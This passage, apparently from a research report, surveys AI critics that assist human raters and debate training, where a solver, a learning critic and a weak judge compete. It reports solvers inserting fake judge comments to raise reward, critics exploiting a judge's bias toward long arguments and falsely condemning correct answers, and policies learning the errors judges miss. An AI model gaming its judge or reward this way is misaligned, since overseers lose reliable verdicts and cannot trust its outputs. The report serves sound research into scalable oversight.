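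Assistance worked better on a task that mainly involved finding facts in documents. A court can issue a *default judgment* against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented the judgment altogether. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, though the files average 55 pages.

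The researchers built an assistant that checks each legal requirement, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and links its explanation to quotes in the files. Software confirms that each quote appears in the files. In a randomized experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate in judging requirements and 25.9% faster. They relied on some wrong recommendations that unaided students would have avoided, but caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

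Unlike the most successful display in the fact-checking experiment, this assistant showed its judgments. Its citations are probably why it still helped, since a student could compare a date with the highlighted line in seconds. Each student also had 80 minutes of training, and the task was unusually well defined, which makes it more like checking a discharge summary against a letter than judging an open-ended answer.

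A critic may also help produce the comparisons that train reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build such a dataset, people without AI tools agreed with verified labels 81% and 76% of the time in the two categories tested. With AI help and retrieved examples, agreement rose to 93% and 84%. The researchers also found that different models had their own strong biases as annotators, which an agreement rate doesn't measure.

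### Code review since CriticGPT

OpenAI now uses an AI reviewer on all code changes in its internal repositories. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that can read the whole codebase and run programs, whereas CriticGPT saw only a short piece of code. Both abilities helped it find more serious bugs with fewer false alarms.

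OpenAI deliberately gave up some detection to make the comments more reliable, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. A comment should make this quantity as large as possible:

P(correct) × cost avoided − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose fixing a real bug now saves an hour later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is worth making if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. In training, a missed error also earns reward and becomes more common, so a lower threshold may be better. Trębacz and colleagues likewise accept more false alarms from automated checks used in training, and recommend against using one reviewer for both jobs.

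Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many comments were correct or how many bugs the reviewer missed. Authors acted on 46% of comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 53% of those on human-written changes. The reviewer also found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human code. The gap could come from shared blind spots, since the same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, or the bugs in Codex's code could have been harder to find.

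In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that some people had already begun to treat the reviewer's approval as verification. OpenAI monitors how often problems get through and didn't consider this a major problem at the time.

Approval from a current AI reviewer is still weak evidence that a patch is correct. In the November 2026 tests reported in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, the source of the earlier prices for AI patch reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of wrong patches at high effort and 67% at low effort. The smaller Haiku accepted 51% and 78%, respectively. All these wrong patches had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, so they were the kind of errors that a first check misses. The real miss rates may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches it's debatable whether the original request required what the stricter tests checked. False alarms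 were less common, occurring in 27 of 315 reviews of correct patches.

### A more even pattern or a different one?

Most of these studies measure whether assistance improves accuracy. Which errors remain also matters for training. A critic could help raters detect errors more evenly across different kinds of answer, or raters could stop looking for errors themselves and miss whatever the critic misses.

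In the earlier example, raters catch a wrong dose 60% of the time in prose and 20% of the time in a table. Suppose that a rater always confirms a correct comment and that, within each layout, the rater's misses are independent of the critic's. If the critic finds a share c of the errors and the rater alone finds h, a rater who also keeps searching catches

1 − (1 − h)(1 − c)

of them, while a rater who only checks the critic's comments catches c.

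| Type of check | Caught in prose | Caught in a table | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Critic finds 70% in both layouts, rater keeps searching | 88% | 76% | 12 points |
| Critic finds 70% in both layouts, rater only checks comments | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Critic finds 70% in prose and 30% in tables, rater keeps searching | 88% | 44% | 44 points |
| Critic finds 70% in prose and 30% in tables, rater only checks comments | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

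In the fourth row, the critic improves detection in both layouts but widens the gap between them, so the remaining errors shift toward tables slightly faster than with no critic. A critic can also create a gap where none existed. If it finds 80% of wrong doses but only 20% of missing drugs, as the judges that overlooked missing facts might, a rater who stops searching will have the same gap.

The most direct evidence on whether people keep searching comes from a controlled experiment with 29 developers. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs. They asked each developer to review three programs: one without help, one with a review by ChatGPT, and one with a review that listed every planted problem. They wrote the last review themselves but presented it as AI-generated. The developers completed 72 reviews.

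Developers working without help commented on very different parts of the code from one another. Those who started from a review mostly stayed with the places it mentioned. They kept 89% of ChatGPT's points on average, and found more minor problems than unaided developers but no more serious ones. They seem to have adopted the critic's choice of where to look much more than they added to their own. The study was small and its ChatGPT reviews came from GPT-4, but a better critic might give people even less reason to look elsewhere.

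The court experiment shows roughly how well each type of defect was detected. The table covers the same cases reviewed with and without the assistant.

| Defect | Number | Caught without assistant | Caught with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment or time limit | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Request exceeds the original complaint | 18 | 61% | 94% |
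| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 50% | 50% |

Overall, detection rose from 67 to 75 of the 89 defects. Most of that gain came from requests that exceeded the complaint, and no other row changed by more than two cases. The gap between the best and worst rates stayed the same, so the assistant helped mainly with one kind of defect and did not make detection even across kinds. The numbers are too small to support further conclusions, and the table compares kinds of defect, not ways of presenting the same defect.

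Critic models and people notice different things, so they may catch more errors together. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers of research papers more often criticized missing comparisons with other methods, while people more often raised computing costs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that the errors AI reviewers accepted were concentrated in particular types of bug. Raters can catch the kinds of errors a critic tends to miss only if they still look for them.

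### A test that would tell

An extension of the planted-error measurement could answer the question:

1. Experts and the developer prepare the outputs as before, with several kinds of planted error and several surface versions of each output.
2. The critic reviews every version once. The developer saves the critiques and records which errors they miss.
3. The developer randomly assigns each version to an unaided rater, a rater with the saved critique, or two unaided raters working separately.
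4. An analyst fits a separate prediction model for each group and for the critic alone, using the kind of error as well as the surface features.

If the critic makes detection more even, the errors that assisted raters miss will be harder to predict than the ones unaided raters miss. If assisted raters have come to miss the same kinds of errors as the critic, a model fitted to the critic's misses will predict theirs well.

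The most informative errors are those the critic missed. If raters who see the critique catch fewer of these errors than unaided raters do, the critique has discouraged them from searching. If the critic misses 30% of errors, the experiment would need about 330 planted errors per group to leave 100 for this comparison.

The comparison includes a pair of unaided raters because adding a second person is the obvious alternative to adding a critic. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the testing of AI-written software, cites classic experiments in which programming teams working separately still made correlated mistakes. A critic should therefore be compared with a real second rater rather than a hypothetical one whose errors are independent of the first's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a similar audit for medicine, which records whether clinicians and a model fail on the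 same cases. It notes that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose tend to be hard for AI as well.

Nobody appears to have published the full test. Jain and colleagues separated the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong, but didn't vary how the sentences looked. The developer should repeat the test once raters have had some practice, and again on the policy's outputs after the policy has been trained on the assisted ratings. The critic should stay fixed throughout, because a critic trained alongside the policy would change with it.

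### Time, false alarms and lost independence

Critics often slow people down. Every form of assistance that Jain and colleagues tested made raters slower. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment saved no time even when the review listed every planted problem, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) mentions an industrial study of 4,335 code changes in which average completion times were longer with automated reviews. Trębacz recalls dismissing a comment on her own code and taking an hour to discover that it was right.

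The law students were faster because a quote can be much quicker to check than to find. The same is true of the apixaban dose. But a comment that a treatment plan is unsafe would take much longer to verify.

If people rated all 512,000 answers in the earlier training run and spent two minutes reading and checking each critique, the critiques would add about 17,000 hours of work. At $20 an hour, that work would cost about $340,000, compared with about $46,000 for the critiques themselves at 9 cents each.

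False alarms take up much of this time when most answers are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the critic flags 70 of these and 10% of the correct ones. It then raises 160 alarms, of which 90 are false. At five minutes per alarm, raters spend seven and a half hours checking the false ones.

Raters will also believe some false alarms, and the effect on training depends on which ones. A critic that flags 2.5 mg of apixaban because 5 mg is more common would object to summary B, which is correct. If raters often accepted such objections, training would push the policy away from correct but unusual doses.

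A loss of independence between raters is harder to notice. If two raters follow the same critic, they miss the same errors, and the second rating adds no protection. They also agree more often, which a developer might mistake for greater reliability. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that a code writer and a code reviewer from the same model family are likely to share blind spots unless the reviewer has a separate specification to check against.

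Developers can preserve some independence by withholding critiques from a random share of ratings and from everyone who does deep audits. Those ratings would show when raters start to depend on the critic. Raters could also record a verdict before they see the critique, which earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found can reduce over-reliance.

Answers that the critic doesn't flag also need ordinary review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated error checks in the US food assistance program. It compared reviewing only the cases that an AI flags with also sending some unflagged cases to ordinary review. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target with the first approach and 25 with the second. The second approach depended less on the AI because people could still find errors it had missed.

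## Training a model against a critic

The critics in those studies stayed the same while people used them, so a policy trained on the resulting ratings could learn to make whatever errors the critic and the rater both miss. *Debate training* lets the critic learn as well. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two agents by having them argue with each other while a person decides which has given the most true and useful information. In recent experiments, one round usually goes like this:

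1. The *solver* answers a question.
2. The *critic* reads the answer and argues that it is wrong.
3. The judge, a weaker model that never changes, reads both and decides whether the answer is correct.
4. If the solver's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r, and training updates both.

If six out of eight verdicts on an answer are "accept", the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount.

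Debate is meant to narrow a question until a weak judge can settle it. In an example from OpenAI, an agent researches holidays and recommends Alaska. A person can't easily tell whether that is the best choice, but two debaters can move to simpler factual disputes until they reach one the person can decide. With summary A, the judge would only have to compare the dose in one table cell with one line of the letter.

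Early training experiments used a more artificial setup. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge answered questions about a story but could read only the passages the debaters quoted. In the newer experiments, the judge sees the whole question and answer.

### Why a critic that learns might help

A fixed judge's weaknesses stay the same throughout training, so the policy can find them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. The model had to answer without reasoning first so that it would make many mistakes. A frozen copy of the original model accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. Judges from two other model families also accepted more wrong answers after training, so replacing the judge would not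 have solved the problem.

A critic earns reward by exposing errors that the judge would otherwise miss. In the earlier two-type example, the check catches 90% of type A errors and 20% of type B. Suppose the critic can learn to point out either type, and the judge rejects 90% of the answers the critic objects to. Learning to point out type A gains the critic nothing, but learning to point out type B raises its reward by an average of 0.7 per error. After that, both types get past the judge 10% of the time, and training no longer favors type B.

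The argument depends on the judge recognizing a valid objection. A weak point is that the critic's reward depends only on the verdict. If the critic convinces the judge that the correct 2.5 mg dose in summary B is wrong, it gets the same reward as it would for exposing the real error in summary A.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

The most direct test so far comes from Google DeepMind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the test questions itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, which imitates a future in which an older model supervises a newer one.

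The questions were mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Each had a known answer, which the researchers used to measure accuracy but kept out of debate training. Both roles could reason privately before writing the text that the judge saw. The judge gave eight verdicts on each answer, and their average was the solver's reward. Each run limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones.

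To measure how well the verdicts matched the truth, the researchers used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. If 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 630 of these and 90 of the wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.61. If the policy then learns to make errors that the judge misses, and the judge accepts 240 of the 300 wrong answers, the coefficient drops to 0.14. The share of accepted answers rises from 72% to 87%, which looks like progress to anyone who sees only the reward.

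In the three runs without a critic, the correlation fell steadily and the reward kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then declined. In the four runs with a critic, the correlation held for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy on new questions was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% in a single run that rewarded true answers directly, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that training with a critic gave the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too high because they treated several answers to the same question as independent.

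Without a critic, the solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent into its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained them 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't learn to fake comments, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

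Kenton and colleagues also trained models on only a fifth of the questions. Skill at persuading the judge carried over to new questions better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical methods are more specific. If so, even a few questions with exploitable errors could teach a policy habits it uses everywhere.

To weaken the judge, the researchers switched off its reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words. A critic still improved this judge's verdicts, and letting the solver reply to the critic improved them further, to nearly the accuracy of the normal judge with a critic alone. The solver's reply made no difference with the normal judge.

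### What stable judging shows

Kenton and colleagues don't know which of several possible causes produced the gain of two percentage points. The correlation bears more directly on whether a policy can learn what a judge misses, because it compares the judge's verdicts with the truth on the policy's answers as the policy changes. In the runs without a critic, the judge was frozen, so its verdicts could get worse only because the answers had changed.

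The coefficient also depends on the share of answers that are correct, but not enough to explain a large fall. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones throughout, raising that share from 65% to 75% lowers the coefficient only from 0.62 to 0.60.

A stable correlation can still hide a pattern in what the judge detects. A critic might help the judge catch more arithmetic slips but miss more misread questions, leaving the total unchanged. The coefficient also combines missed errors with wrong rejections, although the two affect training differently. It is based only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct. The experiment didn't include a breakdown by kind of error and surface features, which would be needed to show that the misses had become less predictable. Ideally, such a breakdown would use planted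 errors.

### Critics that exploit the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every question because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Word limits stopped this, but the critic still learned to put winning before honesty. The usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did later. When it was allowed 150 words, it used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

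In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on difficult competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. They tried a short debate with one critique and a longer one in which the solver replied and the critic had the last word. In both, the solver was more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on true answers.

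After about 50 updates of the longer debate, however, the judge's verdicts became much worse, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms. It would first agree that the solution appeared correct, then call it incorrect in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters. The published results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic.

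The solver kept improving even though the judge rejected most of its correct answers, probably because training compared each answer with others to the same question. If the judge accepts 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, the correct ones still earn more reward on average. But if the critic got the judge to reject every answer, the solver would have nothing to learn from.

Wells and colleagues blame the debate rules, under which the critic gained nothing by being honest and always spoke last. The main DeepMind debates shared both rules, yet the judge still performed well, so the rules can't be the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues suggest a different cause. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this led Wells's team to handicap it with a limit of 768 tokens per turn. The two projects also used different judges and critique limits, and no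 experiment has separated the effects of these factors.

Several changes might reduce the critic's reward for false objections. Wells and colleagues suggest a large penalty when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic only names one requirement that the answer probably violates, and a separate validator checks it. In the discharge-letter example, the critic would have to claim that the apixaban dose differs from the one on page four. A program would then compare the two numbers, so strong language wouldn't affect the result.

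A critic might still attack something the answer never said. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts the method to questions about social situations in video clips. To prevent this problem, it uses another frozen model to confirm that each disputed claim comes from the quoted part of the answer.

The judge's behavior also affects whether a critic helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles, without training any of the models. In three pairs, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with showing the judge only the solver's case. Adding a critic did not help in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge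 at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them.

One judge that didn't benefit, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In the three successful pairs, the judge checked the critic's claims and ended up about as good as the critic at classifying answers. This is an improvement only if the critic is better at it than the judge alone.

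### Does the critic have to learn?

In preliminary runs at DeepMind, training against a critic that never changed worked no better than training without one, and sometimes worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the solver, but they give few details of those runs.

Gould and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*. They imitated training by selecting among existing texts:

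1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 answers to a question and 50 critiques of each answer.
2. A weaker judge estimates the probability that each answer wins against each of its critiques.
3. To imitate a stronger critic, the researchers favor the critiques that lower an answer's chances the most.
4. To imitate a stronger solver, they favor the answers that do best against those critiques.

On programming questions, selecting the answers that the judge rated highest without a critique lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this, but strengthening that critic made almost no difference. The same was true on average for formal proofs and visual puzzles. A reply from the solver raised accuracy on programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

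The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic. Selecting from the original 50 answers also can't produce a strategy that none of them uses, whereas the solver at DeepMind developed its fake comments over many updates. Gould and colleagues suggest that a stronger critic may help only once the solver has learned to exploit an ordinary one. That would reconcile the two results, but testing it would require full training runs with both fixed and learning critics.

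### Allowing for human errors in unknown places

In practice a model would judge most debates, perhaps after learning from human verdicts on a sample of them, and those verdicts can be wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than two in five verdicts wrong. Hearing from a single advocate didn't help. Accuracy started low partly because the researchers deliberately recruited about equal numbers of people with correct and incorrect beliefs about each topic.

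Hilton and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute propose a way to tolerate such mistakes in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. They consider debates that break a large question into many small ones for people to answer. They assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of these small questions, but that nobody knows which. Formally, if questions x come from a distribution μ,

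P(the human answer to x is wrong) ≤ ε

The proposal then lets the critic decide where the errors are. Before the debate, the critic chooses a rule that picks out at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ, and it can replace the human answers to those questions with anything it likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, the solver wins exactly when it has an argument that survives errors on any set of questions of that size. Such an argument also survives the errors that people really make.

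Suppose three kinds of evidence each establish the patient's apixaban dose: the discharge letter, the current prescription, and the patient's age, weight and kidney results. If each kind accounts for 0.5% of all questions and ε is 1%, the critic can override two of them, but the solver still wins with the third. With only the letter, the solver would lose even though the dose was right.

This stops a conclusion from depending on any small set of human answers, including those that a policy has learned to exploit, but it doesn't make human errors less predictable.

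A reader's comment on the post points out that if the critic sees the main question before it chooses its rule, it can target every small question that matters. In the example, it could override every answer about the patient, since these would be far less than 1% of all questions, and no amount of evidence about the patient would help. Counting the fraction within each debate would prevent this, but then people would have to be mostly right in every debate.

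The value of ε is also uncertain, because training can change which questions people have to answer. Developers can observe the new mix of questions, but they still have to assume how often people answer those questions incorrectly. Hilton and Irving's replies suggest two ways to set ε. Developers could have larger expert teams spend more time on some of the questions and compare their answers, or they could raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little.

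The critic's rule would also be too large to write down. Hilton and Irving therefore suggest freezing a copy of the critic at the start and asking it about each small question as it arises. Software would test the copy on questions drawn from μ to make sure it doesn't override too many. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, and the post doesn't solve that problem.

Even rare mistakes by the judge may do much harm when debaters learn from its verdicts. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study learners that never see true answers, only the outcomes of debates. They prove that for any number d above 1, there are problems a learner can master with at most d mistakes if every verdict is reliable, but on which k false verdicts cause mistakes in proportion to d × k. In ordinary learning from labeled answers, the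 extra mistakes grow roughly in proportion to k alone. The theorem concerns worst cases, so typical problems may be much easier, but it means that a small ε doesn't by itself guarantee a small error rate in the trained model.

### What debate training costs

Training against a critic takes more computation because each answer needs a critique and the judge has more to read. At DeepMind, only about half of each batch trained the solver, and the learning rate had to be a quarter as high to keep the two roles stable, so the solver took more updates to reach its peak. Using one model for both roles may also make them interfere with each other, but using separate models would double the memory needed for parameters.

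Wells and colleagues estimate that training their fairly small model for 100 updates, with 512 debates per update, costs about $250. Testing four versions of the rules three times each would cost $3,000, and a larger or newer model could easily cost ten times as much. Such testing is hard to avoid, given how quickly the critic took over without a word limit.

The 150-word limit may not leave enough room to explain a subtle mistake, and persuading the judge of the truth is already difficult. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with known answers, it learned to recognize wrong solutions but improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the right verdict.

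Using a better judge, where one is available, may be a simpler option. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small models on school mathematics against various fixed judges. Late in training, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted nearly all wrong answers, while one with 7 billion from the same family accepted about half. Better judges were generally fooled less by the end, but the study couldn't establish whether the gap in ability between the model being trained and the judge also mattered.

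Zhou found that the order of the judge's work also matters. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 71.9%, and training on its verdicts didn't raise that rate. But the judge must be able to solve the problem. The DeepMind judge failed on about a third of its questions, so it would reject many correct answers if it accepted only those that matched its own. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a discharge summary, also have no single answer to match.
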